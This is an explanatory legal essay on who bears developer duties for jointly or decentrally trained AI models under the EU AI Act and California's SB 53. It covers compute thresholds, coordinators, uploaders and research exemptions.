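# Who counts as the legal developer of a collaboratively or decentrally trained AI model

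## How one model comes to have many makers

The legal developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is the person or organisation that bears the legal duties of making it. This party is the "provider" in the European Union's AI Act and the "frontier developer" in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most powerful models. For most well-known models the developer is obvious, because one company hired the researchers, paid for the computers, ran the training and sells the result. Other models have several makers. Universities build some of them jointly, foundations donate the computing power for others, and in a few cases strangers have trained a model together over the internet. Each contributor does part of a developer's work, and it is hard to know which part makes someone the developer in law.

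### Training and weights

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which determine what text it produces for a given input. Training sets these weights. The computer takes a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one), shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and then moves to the next batch. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, took roughly 235,000 such updates. The finished weights are the valuable product, and anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further without help from its makers.

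Training a large model on one processor would take far too long, so thousands share the work, and they have to exchange updates after each batch. For years, this confined training to single buildings with very fast internal cables. Epoch AI calculates that training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size would take about 5,000 years if the machines exchanged every update over ordinary home connections. Newer methods let each machine or cluster work alone for a while before exchanging updates with the others. Using one such method, DiLoCo, researchers ran up to 500 steps between exchanges and lost only a little quality. This makes it practical for machines with different owners to train one model.

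### Who does what in a joint run

In a hypothetical project, a university institute designs a model, chooses the training text and directs the run. A foundation lends the processors but takes no part in the work. Thirty research groups and hobbyists clean data or connect their own machines. When training ends, one of the hobbyists uploads the weights to a public repository, where anyone can download them.

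The institute is the coordinator because it started the run, designed it and directs it. The foundation is a compute donor, a party that gives processors, or the money for them, without directing how they are used. The thirty groups and hobbyists are contributors, who supply work, data or a machine to a run that someone else designed. The hobbyist who published the weights is also the uploader.

One organisation often holds more than one role. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Covenant AI trained with outside participants over the internet. According to Clark (*ImportAI 449*, 2026), about 20 participants supplied the machines, and Covenant wrote the software that coordinated them. Lidin and colleagues also set the training recipe and released the weights under an open licence, so the coordinator was also the uploader. Contributors are not always volunteers,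 and the Covenant software includes a scheme for rewarding participants whose work improves the model.

A contributor may also know very little about the model. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a training run by the company Pluralis Research that split the model into seven consecutive pieces. Each contributing machine held one piece and received numbers from the piece before it. The machine's owner could not have run the finished model, let alone tested it.

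### Distributed and decentralised training

Policy writers often use "distributed" and "decentralised" interchangeably. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, propose a distinction. In distributed training, one central entity coordinates training across several distant sites, and their example is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Decentralised training uses computers that a community provides and has no central coordinating entity. Their example is INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained with partners on several continents.

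The term "decentralized training" has no settled meaning. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, applies "decentralized" to training that a single technology company spreads over several data centres. The legal developer in such a case is no harder to identify than if the training took place in one building, because the company directs all of the sites. Identifying the developer becomes harder when the machines have many owners.

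The stricter definition, under which a decentralised run has no organisation in charge, would describe nothing that anyone had built, since Kryś and colleagues observe that no training protocol had become fully decentralised when they wrote. They note that a run can stay centralised because all updates pass through one server, or because an organisation decides what each machine does and monitors whether it does it. A run without a central server can still have such an organisation, and a regulator would look for the organisation. The weaker definition is more useful. It covers any run in which many parties own the machines and the machines work together over the internet, whether or not somebody is in charge.

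Two reports from 2026 provide evidence on whether the observation still holds. Both describe permissionless training runs, which anyone running the software could join without an organiser's approval. These runs were more open than INTELLECT-1, which admitted only approved participants.

In the Covenant run, a supervisory program called a validator scored the updates that participants submitted and selected which ones would enter the model in each round. Lidin and colleagues made other decisions themselves. They lengthened the training schedule when fewer machines turned up than the plan required, and they ran the last stage of training off the network.

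The Pluralis run also depended on one company's machines. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines joined and left while training an 8.6-billion-parameter model. Avraham and colleagues write in their introduction that no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster, but they later say that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". A component named the Authorizer checked each newcomer's software, assigned the machine to a piece of the model and controlled how fast newcomers entered. Only Pluralis machines did the averaging that kept the copies of each piece in agreement. Avraham and colleagues also say that no party ever possesses the full weights. This is true of the contributors, but it is hard to reconcile with the fact that Pluralis's own machines regularly saved copies of the pieces to cloud storage. A coordinator-free protocol remains the company's stated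 goal. As of mid-2026, then, neither run is a counterexample to what Kryś and colleagues reported a year earlier, because somebody still operates the system that strangers can now join without asking.

### How large is the run?

Whether any duties arise at all depends largely on training compute, the number of arithmetic steps that went into training. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are the fullest official account of how to count it. For ordinary large language models the European Commission accepts a simple approximation:

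C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (in practice, the number of weights) and D the number of tokens the model trains on. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Suppose the institute's model has 40 billion parameters and trains on 5 trillion tokens. Then C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

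The formula assumes a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* cites Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which has 2 trillion parameters in total and 288 billion active for any one token. For these models, P should include only the active parameters. If the institute's model had 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion were active, the answer would still be 1.2 × 10²⁴. Using the total by mistake would give a figure ten times as large and put the model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

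The Commission also allows providers to estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of processors by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. This is awkward in a joint run because machines can join and leave during training. In the Pluralis run they joined 669 times and left 607 times, and only a party with records of the whole run could work out the total. The numbers of parameters and tokens are much easier to find out. Providers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30%.

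The compute total is the same no matter who owned the processors. If several groups train models separately and then merge the weights, the Commission counts the compute behind all the merged weights toward the higher of the two EU thresholds. A collaboration therefore cannot lower its total by dividing the work.

| Training compute | Where it applies | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU AI Act | Indicative sign that a model is "general-purpose", so that its provider has basic duties |
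| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Presumption that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Training above this level can make a party a "frontier developer" |

The institute's model falls between the first and second thresholds. The lowest threshold is only a guide. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much compute went into it, and a smaller model that can do a wide range of tasks may be. The European Commission changed the figure to 10²³ FLOP after its public consultation. It decided that several of its earlier reference models, which had used less compute than this, did not represent what the Act should cover, because academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research. The threshold therefore deliberately excludes many small academic models. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News*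 (2026), a law firm's update from July 2026, still gives 10²³ after that year's amendments to the Act.

The 10²⁵ threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to cross it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

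Models trained over the internet are near the bottom of this scale. The formula gives about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP for the Pluralis model, which is below every line, and about 4.8 × 10²³ for Covenant-72B, which is above the lowest. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest such runs were about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs, but growing around twentyfold a year. It also estimated that a network as powerful as Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to pass the EU's upper line but not the American one.

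### Why a law needs someone to name

Somebody has to carry out the duties that apply above these thresholds. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of human control among the risks these providers must address.

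A regulator also needs someone to hold responsible for a model. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, demand information, restrict access to models, order providers to take them off the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers all depend on there being someone who has records, controls the model and, for a fine to matter, has money.

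In a joint training run, different parties may have these things. In the hypothetical case, there are five possible answers to who the developer is.

The coordinator is the natural first choice for legal developer. The institute, for example, chose the model's design and data and already knows enough to write the documentation. But a coordinator can also be a chat group with no legal existence or bank account.

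The compute donor usually has both, and the run could not have happened without it. But the foundation that lent the processors never saw the training data and had no say in the design, and a law that held it responsible for the model would give it a good reason to stop lending them.

The contributors literally made the model, but each did only a small part. Someone who connected a single machine for a weekend cannot evaluate the finished model or report incidents two years later.

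The uploader is often the easiest party to find, because the repository shows an account name. Uploading makes the model available to others, but the uploader may have done nothing else and cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

The last possibility is that the duties fall on no one, either because no party fits the law's wording or because regulators cannot find or fine the party that does. Kryś and colleagues fear this outcome for a network that truly had no coordinator, where they see "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". It could also happen in a well-organised project if each participant did slightly less than the definition requires.

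## The EU AI Act: the "provider" of a model made by a group

The AI Act has one definition of "provider", in Article 3(3), which applies to both large companies and volunteer groups. To be a provider, a party must develop a general-purpose AI model or have someone else develop it, and must release it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the model. The party can be any "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body". The Act has no separate rule for models with several makers. The main guidance on them is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), where the Commission explains how it interprets the definition and intends to enforce it.

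### Who develops a model

Almost anyone can be a provider, since the definition covers companies, private individuals and public authorities, including public universities, ministries and research agencies. For informal groups, the most important words in the definition are "or other body". These words come after "natural or legal person", so they would add little if they covered only organisations with legal personality. An unincorporated research collective could therefore be a provider, although no court has confirmed this reading.

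A provider must develop the model or have it developed. The second option covers a party that commissions a model, such as a foundation that pays an institute to build one and publishes the result as its own. A compute donor will normally fall outside the definition, because only lending processors to a project does not amount to commissioning a model.

"Develops" is harder to apply, because the Act does not define the word. In ordinary speech, the institute and the thirty contributors in the hypothetical project all help to develop the model. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the provider as an entity that develops the model, or has it developed, and also places it on the market under its own name. Most of them, including a hobbyist who cleaned data and published nothing, fall outside the definition because they do not place the model on the market.

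The condition about the name can cause problems in a joint project. If the partners release the model under the project's name instead of the institute's, then under a literal reading the collaboration would seem to be the provider, even if the institute made nearly every decision.

### When a group places a model on the market

Under Article 3(9), placing a model on the market means making it available on the EU market for the first time. Under Article 3(10), making it available means supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU that place models on the EU market. This rule remains in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act marked up with this year's amendments.

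Under the Commission's broad view of supply, a group can place a model on the market by uploading it to a public repository, offering access through a cloud service, copying it onto a customer's machines or building it into a chatbot. Internal use can also count if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. For example, if a university in the consortium used the unpublished model to rank applicants, the consortium might have placed it on the market.

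The term "commercial activity" leaves universities and volunteers the most room for argument. The Commission refers readers to the Blue Guide, its 2022 handbook on EU product rules, for the meaning of "placing on the market". Under the guide, an activity is commercial if the supplier provides goods in a business-related context, which a non-profit organisation may do. Whether it does depends on the case, including how regularly it supplies products, the products' characteristics and the supplier's intentions. Occasional supply by charities or hobbyists should in principle not count as commercial.

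If an institute publishes a new model every year and industrial partners build products on it, its activity looks commercial even though it earns nothing. A few hobbyists who publish one model and then stop have a good case that their activity is not commercial. A public consortium that releases one large model is harder to classify, because it supplies models only occasionally, but businesses use this kind of product and an open licence encourages them to do so.

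The Commission's guidelines offer some support to both sides. The higher compute threshold, which leaves out many small academic models, suggests that the Commission does not see non-commercial research as the Act's target. But the guidelines also list a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing on the market, without specifying who the uploader is. The Act's exemptions for open-source models also imply that a party can become a provider by giving a model away. A group would therefore be unwise to rely on its non-profit status alone.

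### The Commission's four examples

The guidelines contain four examples of how to identify the provider. Three are straightforward:

- If one actor develops a model and places it on the market, that actor is the provider.
- If one actor has another develop a model on its behalf and then places the model on the market, the actor that commissioned it is the provider.
- If a developer uploads its model to a repository that someone else hosts, the developer is the provider.

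In the remaining example, a "collaborative or consortium" has different individuals or organisations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market. The Commission writes that the coordinator is usually the provider, but that the collaborative or consortium might be instead, and it calls for a case-by-case assessment.

If the institute in the hypothetical project releases the model, it is the likely provider because it is the coordinator. The thirty contributors and the foundation would then have no duties as providers. Naming the coordinator is practical because a regulator can write to one organisation instead of pursuing thirty.

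The example is narrower than it first appears because it describes a group that has a model developed *for it*, as if the group were separate from the developers. In many collaborations, the members develop the model themselves. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) describes the example as covering models developed "by or for" a consortium, and adds that who counts as the provider depends partly on contractual arrangements. Both additions are sensible, but neither is in the guidelines.

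The Commission also does not explain what happens when a group has no coordinator. Its only alternative is to treat the group itself as the provider, which works well enough for a registered association. If the group is a chat channel with a changing membership, the Commission would have to argue that the channel is an "other body" under Article 3(3). Even if it won that argument, it would still need someone to respond to its requests and pay any fine.

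The Commission also lists no factors for the case-by-case assessment, but two can be inferred from other parts of the law. Article 3(3) makes the name on the release relevant. In a footnote on who counts as having modified a model, the Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. This factor would also make sense for a joint training run, because a party without the weights can neither evaluate the model nor protect it from theft. In the hypothetical project, both factors would point to the institute if it kept the weights and released them under its own name. They would conflict if the institute kept the weights but the partners published under a shared project name.

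The AI Act also has no equivalent of the joint controllers in EU data protection law, who share responsibility for the same processing. The partners can agree that one will write the documentation and another will handle copyright. Such an agreement may help show who did what, but it does not bind the Commission in deciding who the provider is.

This part of the guidelines barely changed during drafting. The *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which the Commission's AI Office opened in April 2025, already contained the consortium example in almost the same words. The Commission changed much else after the consultation. It raised the compute threshold tenfold, rewrote the test for parties that modify a model, and gave developers outside the EU a way to avoid becoming providers. Under the draft, a developer that supplied its model outside the EU remained the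 provider if a customer later built it into a product for the EU market.

### Is the uploader the provider?

When a maker uploads its own model to a repository, the provider is the maker, not the company that runs the repository. Uploading can meet part of the definition, but the uploader must also have developed the model or had it developed. In the hypothetical project, one of the thirty contributors published the institute's weights, and who counts as the provider depends on how that contributor came to publish them.

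If the institute asked the hobbyist to publish the model in the institute's name, the institute is likely the provider, because the hobbyist only carried out the release. The hobbyist's role is then similar to that of a repository that stores the files.

If the hobbyist published the weights without permission, the institute developed the model but only the hobbyist, who did not direct its development, supplied it. The definition requires one party to have done both, so neither fits it. The Commission could argue that the hobbyist helped to develop the model by cleaning data, and this argument would be stronger if the hobbyist presented the model as their own work. But it would make the hobbyist responsible for documenting a training run they knew little about, and it would conflict with the Commission's usual preference for treating the coordinator as the provider.

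The answer may be different under the rule on commercial activity. A single upload by a hobbyist is probably not a commercial activity, and if it isn't, nobody has yet placed the model on the market in the legal sense. If the institute itself later publishes the model in the course of a commercial activity, that would be the first placing on the market, and the institute would become the provider. Until then the model might have no provider, even if thousands of people had downloaded it.

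Someone who contributed nothing to a model might also publish its weights under a new name. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk AI system (such as some tools for hiring or credit scoring) that is already on the market takes over the provider's duties. The Act has no matching rule for general-purpose models, and its definitions of importers and distributors cover only AI systems. Someone who renames a model without changing it may therefore have no duties as a model provider. If they build the model into a product such as a chatbot, however, the Act's separate rules for providers of AI systems apply.

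Someone who mirrors a model on another site after its maker has published it does not become its provider, because the copy is not the first supply of the model.

### What the provider must do

The provider's duties depend on the model's risk and its licence. The table follows the European Commission's summary of them.

| Duty | General-purpose model | General-purpose model that meets the open-source conditions | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
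|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
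| Report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

The two duties that remain for open-source models are awkward for a collaboration. The provider has to summarise the training content, so if thirty groups supplied data, the institute needs a record from each of them. These records are much easier to collect during the project than after the groups have dispersed.

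The open-source exemptions have three main conditions. The licence must let anyone freely obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Access must also be free of charge. The Commission rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those that require a separate licence above a certain number of users. It accepts a requirement to credit the makers, as well as narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate and do not discriminate.

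One partner's demands can make the whole group lose its exemption. If one university insists on a research-only licence, the provider must write the full documentation even though everyone can download the weights. Monetising the model can also end the exemption. The Commission considers a model monetised if it is free for academics but businesses must pay, or if the provider hosts it exclusively on a site that charges users or shows them paid advertising. Optional paid support is acceptable as long as the model remains free and usable without it. A company in the consortium could therefore sell consulting or a premium version, and the group would keep the exemption.

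### The research exclusions

Article 2 contains two exclusions for research, which universities may hope will free them from these duties altogether. One of them, Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This includes ordinary work during a joint training run, such as partners exchanging unfinished weights for research. The definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception for models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 2(8) and the exception in the definition both stop applying when the model is released. In a recital that the AI Office quotes in its consultation document, the EU legislators state that the Act applies once a model goes on the market after such work.

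Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development, and it can still apply once the model is in use. A consortium that built a model to study how language models learn, and shared it only with other researchers, would have a strong claim to this exclusion. The claim is weaker if the consortium publishes the weights for everyone, because it is hard to argue that research is a model's sole purpose when companies may also use it in their products.

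A research-only licence supports the claim under Article 2(6) that the model serves science alone, but it disqualifies the model from the open-source exemptions. An open licence weakens that claim but keeps the exemptions available. If the institute chose a research-only licence and a court rejected the claim, the institute would owe the full documentation. An open licence is the safer choice for a group that expects companies to use its model, since the two remaining duties are much lighter than the full list.

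### Keeping a model out of the EU

Under the Commission's guidelines, a group outside the EU is normally the provider even if its model reaches the EU only inside another company's product. The group can avoid this by ruling out, "in a clear and unequivocal way", the distribution and use of the model in the EU, including in products for the EU market. A company that builds the model into an EU product anyway then becomes the model's provider.

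This may suit a volunteer collective with no lawyers and no wish to deal with European regulators. It may suit the company much less, because the company would have to produce documentation and a summary of the training content for a model it did not train, using whatever records the volunteers had left. Excluding the EU also conflicts with the usual aims of an open project. A licence that does so is unlikely to qualify as open-source, because the Commission requires such a licence to give access to anyone interested, without unfair discrimination by country of origin.

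The Commission wrote this rule for companies that integrate a model into a product. The Commission does not discuss what happens if someone outside the group ignores the exclusion and uploads the weights alone to a European repository. It also does not say whether a sentence in the licence is enough, or whether the group must block European downloads. A group that wants to rely on the rule would be safer doing both.

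### Counting compute before training starts

Some duties apply before the model is finished. The provider of a model that will pass 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will be reached. The Commission says providers should estimate the total compute before they start the main pretraining run, so that they know in time. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should monitor actual and expected compute use throughout training and afterwards.

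The institute's planned run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is about an eighth of the 10²⁵ threshold. To reach the threshold with the same 40 billion parameters, the institute would have to train on about 42 trillion tokens instead of 5 trillion.

Compute that partners use outside the main training run can also count toward the 10²⁵ threshold. If a partner uses a second model to write a million practice problems, keeps the best hundred thousand for training and never publishes the set, the Commission counts the compute for generating all one million. It does not count compute for safety tests, or for failed experiments that only taught the researchers something. The coordinator therefore needs figures from partners whose machines never took part in the main run.

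The notification duty is hard to apply to a training run that strangers can join. The coordinator may not know how many machines will take part or when training will end, and if there is no coordinator, it is unclear who should make the estimate. The timing is also a legal problem, because a party becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, yet the notification may be due months earlier. The only workable reading is that the duty falls on whoever intends to release the model. An organised consortium can settle who that is in its founding agreement, but a loose collective may not decide until training is over.

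### When one partner pretrains and another continues

Partners often divide the work by stage. The institute might pretrain the model and hand the weights to a company, which trains the model further on medical or legal text. If the company does this on the institute's behalf, the Commission regards the further training as a later stage of the same model's lifecycle, and the institute remains the only provider.

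If the company acts for itself, the Commission asks whether the extra training has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. A third of the institute's 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 4 × 10²³, which the company would reach after training a dense model of 40 billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens. If it trained on 2 trillion tokens and released the result, it would be the provider of the modified model, but its documentation, copyright policy and training summary would cover only its own changes and data. If it trained on only 1 trillion, it would normally have no duties as a model provider.

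A company that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk. The summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu presents these fallback thresholds as the general rule. For the institute's partner, that would give a threshold of about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a twelfth of the correct figure.

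The institute may have duties even if it never publishes the model. The Commission considers a model to be on the market once its developer first makes it available to another actor on the EU market, and it considers that developer the provider. Handing the model to a partner could count if it happened in the course of a commercial activity, but would be less likely to count if the partners were still developing one model together.

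The test also leaves a gap near the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one partner pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another independently adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total, 1.05 × 10²⁵, is over the threshold, but the second partner used only 31% of the original compute, so on the compute test alone neither partner would have the heavier duties. The AI Office's draft presumed that the second partner was the provider of a systemic-risk model if that partner knew, or should have known, the original figure. The final guidelines have no such rule. The Commission could still find that the extra training had significantly changed the systemic risk, or it could designate the model as a systemic-risk model on other grounds.

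### The law in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as the jointly built BLOOM, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office used its power to demand information from model providers for the first time, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU. Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models are general-purpose or pose systemic risk, and to have drafted the documentation. It asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions. A consortium that has not yet agreed who its provider is would struggle to answer such a request.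 No decision on the provider of a jointly made model had become public by early December.

This year's amendments did not settle the matter either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. It postponed many of the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market", the research exclusions or the open-source exemptions. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, confirms that the amendments neither suspended nor deferred the duties for general-purpose models. The Omnibus did change how the Commission assesses and approves codes of practice, the voluntary documents that providers can follow to show compliance.

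Small groups also did not get a lower maximum fine. The maximum for a model provider is never below €15 million, so a collective with no income faces the same ceiling as a medium-sized company. The European Union did introduce a gentler rule for somewhat larger firms, which caps a fine at a share of turnover or a fixed sum, whichever is lower, but that rule applies only under the article on fines for other breaches of the Act. The Commission must still keep any fine proportionate, and a fine near the maximum for a volunteer project is hard to imagine.

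The guidelines are not binding. The Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, and the Court has not yet ruled on who provides a joint model. If the Commission fined an institute as the coordinator of a consortium, the institute would have a serious argument in court, based on the text of Article 3(3), that the consortium was the provider because it had released the model under its own name.

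## California's SB 53: the "frontier developer" of a shared training run

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. Under SB 53, the identity of the frontier developer depends on who trained the model and how much computing power they used, whereas the identity of the provider under EU law depends on who releases the model. SB 53's definition has no condition about markets, names or commercial activity, so it can cover volunteers who give a model away and even a consortium that never publishes its model.

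The law applies only to training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. The institute's planned run would have to be more than eighty times larger to pass that threshold, and Covenant-72B's about two hundred times larger. If runs over the internet kept growing twentyfold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated, they would go from Covenant-72B's size to the threshold in about two years.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

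The definition is in section 22757.11(h) of California's Business and Professions Code. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws, contains the full text. A frontier developer must meet three conditions:

- It is "a person".
- It "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model.
- It "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of computing power to train that model.

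A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, which makes the term close to the EU's "general-purpose model". The count includes operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes.

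The compute threshold therefore applies to both the model and the person. When a company trains a model alone, its own compute equals the model's total, and some legal summaries omit the requirement for the person. The National Law Review, for example, describes a frontier developer as any person that has trained, or started training, a frontier model. Under that description, every member of a consortium might qualify.

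The condition about the person's own use of computing power covers a company at the start of a run, when it "intends to use" the required amount but has used almost none. A company that downloads someone else's frontier model and adjusts it with a little more training is left out, because it "has used" too little itself. The Legislature does not seem to have had shared runs in mind, and the wording fits them badly.

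### Ten institutions, each below the threshold

Suppose ten institutions train a model together. Each runs its own machines and supplies 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, enough to train a model with 400 billion active parameters on about 46 trillion tokens. One institution, the coordinator, proposed the model, chose the data and directs the run. The result is a frontier model under SB 53, but it is unclear whether anyone counts as its frontier developer.

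On the most literal reading, the shared run has no frontier developer. The test is how much computing power "the person" has used, and each institution has used only about a ninth of the required amount. The definition of a frontier model already covers the model's total, so the words about the person's use should have some additional meaning. The Legislature also wrote that a developer and its affiliates count "collectively" for the revenue test, but it wrote nothing similar for computing power.

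Under this reading, a single company could divide its training among ten subsidiaries, each using 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and none of them would be a frontier developer. The affiliate rule would not prevent this, because it only determines whether an existing frontier developer is a large one. A court would be reluctant to accept that result, especially as the Legislature directed that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". The literal reading also makes the law's application depend on how many institutions share the work, which does not change how dangerous the model is.

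### The coordinator as user of the whole pool

A court could instead treat the coordinator as the frontier developer. The coordinator "initiated" the training in the ordinary sense, and it arguably used all 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, because all ten clusters carried out its training plan.

The meaning of "used" cannot depend on who owns the machines. AI companies often train on processors rented from cloud providers, and in ordinary English the customer uses the processors. If "used" refers to the party whose training job the machines run, the coordinator of a pool is much like a cloud customer. This reading also still protects companies that fine-tune someone else's model, because they did not direct the original run.

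The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, offers some support. It describes a frontier developer as someone who has trained or plans to train a frontier model and "has access to" the necessary computing power. The coordinator has that access through its agreement with the other nine. But the statute is stricter than the analysis, because it requires that the developer has used or intends to use that computing power. California courts may consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, but not to override its text.

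The main objection is that the other members also use their machines. Each institution employs the staff who operate its cluster, and each can stop taking part. It would be odd to describe a university that runs its own supercomputer for months as merely supplying it to somebody else. A simpler explanation for the word "initiated" is that the Legislature wanted to cover developers who have started training a model but not finished.

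If all ten institutions make the decisions together, the argument about directing the run applies to each of them. The definition covers "a person" and doesn't limit each model to one, so all ten could be frontier developers. Each would then have its own duty to publish a transparency report and report incidents, although they could presumably all publish the same document.

### The group as the "person"

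If the ten institutions set up a non-profit corporation that directs the run, the corporation is the obvious frontier developer. It is a legal person, it trained the model, and it used the whole pool as a coordinator would. The developer is harder to identify when the group has only a research agreement, or no agreement at all.

SB 53 does not include "person" among the twelve terms it defines in section 22757.11, and the codified version on the legal database Counsel Stack has the same list. The Business and Professions Code also does not appear to define the term for the whole code. Its unfair competition rules have a definition that includes partnerships, associations and "other organizations of persons", but it applies only to those rules. California's Government Code and Labor Code each have a general definition that includes associations and organisations. The Labor Code's is especially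 relevant because SB 53's whistleblower rules are in that code, although they take the term "frontier developer" from the Business and Professions Code.

These definitions all extend beyond individuals and corporations, so a court would probably read "person" in SB 53 the same way. SB 53's definition of "affiliate" also assumes that one person can control another, which makes sense only if some persons are organisations. California law lets claimants sue an unincorporated association in its own name, and US courts have identified defendants in leaderless networks such as Ooki DAO and Lido DAO.

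The strongest argument against treating a loose group as a person comes from SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 defined "person" to include joint ventures, associations and any other "group of persons acting in concert". Those words would have described the ten institutions almost perfectly. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 omits that wording. The Legislature may have chosen a narrower meaning, but it may equally have thought the ordinary meaning was broad enough. Courts usually give little weight to differences from a bill that never became law.

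The committee's earlier analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), describes a bill that defined a developer as a person that "performs the initial training" of a covered model with enough computing power. Unlike SB 53, that bill did not mention initiating training, so a coordinator that owned no machines would have had a better argument that the other members were the developers.

If a project has its own legal entity, that entity is the most convincing candidate for frontier developer. In a contractual consortium with a clear leader, the leader is the better candidate, because it fits both "initiated" and a normal meaning of "used". For ten equal partners or a crowd of strangers, the literal reading is much harder to reject. No state agency can settle this by regulation. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust who was subject to it, but the Legislature removed that power before passing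 the bill.

### Partners that train one after another

The definition also works badly when partners take turns training a model. Suppose one institution trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and passes it to another, which independently adds 10²⁵. The total of 1.05 × 10²⁶ makes the finished model a frontier model. But the first institution's model was below the threshold, and the second institution used only a tenth of the required operations.

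The second institution might still qualify. The compute condition refers to the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, which include the original training run as well as later changes. If a developer's own total also includes the original run, the second institution is over the threshold. But so is anyone who does even a little fine-tuning on a downloaded frontier model, which makes this interpretation hard to defend.

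According to the committee's 2025 analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups asked the Legislature to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. They also wanted the bill to address downstream developers and open-source models. The enacted law contains no such clause.

### Public universities and national laboratories

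A private university is a person under any of these definitions, but a public university may not be, because California courts presume that general words such as "person" do not cover government bodies if this would interfere with their sovereign powers. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" who could be sued under the state's False Claims Act, but that charter schools and their operators were.

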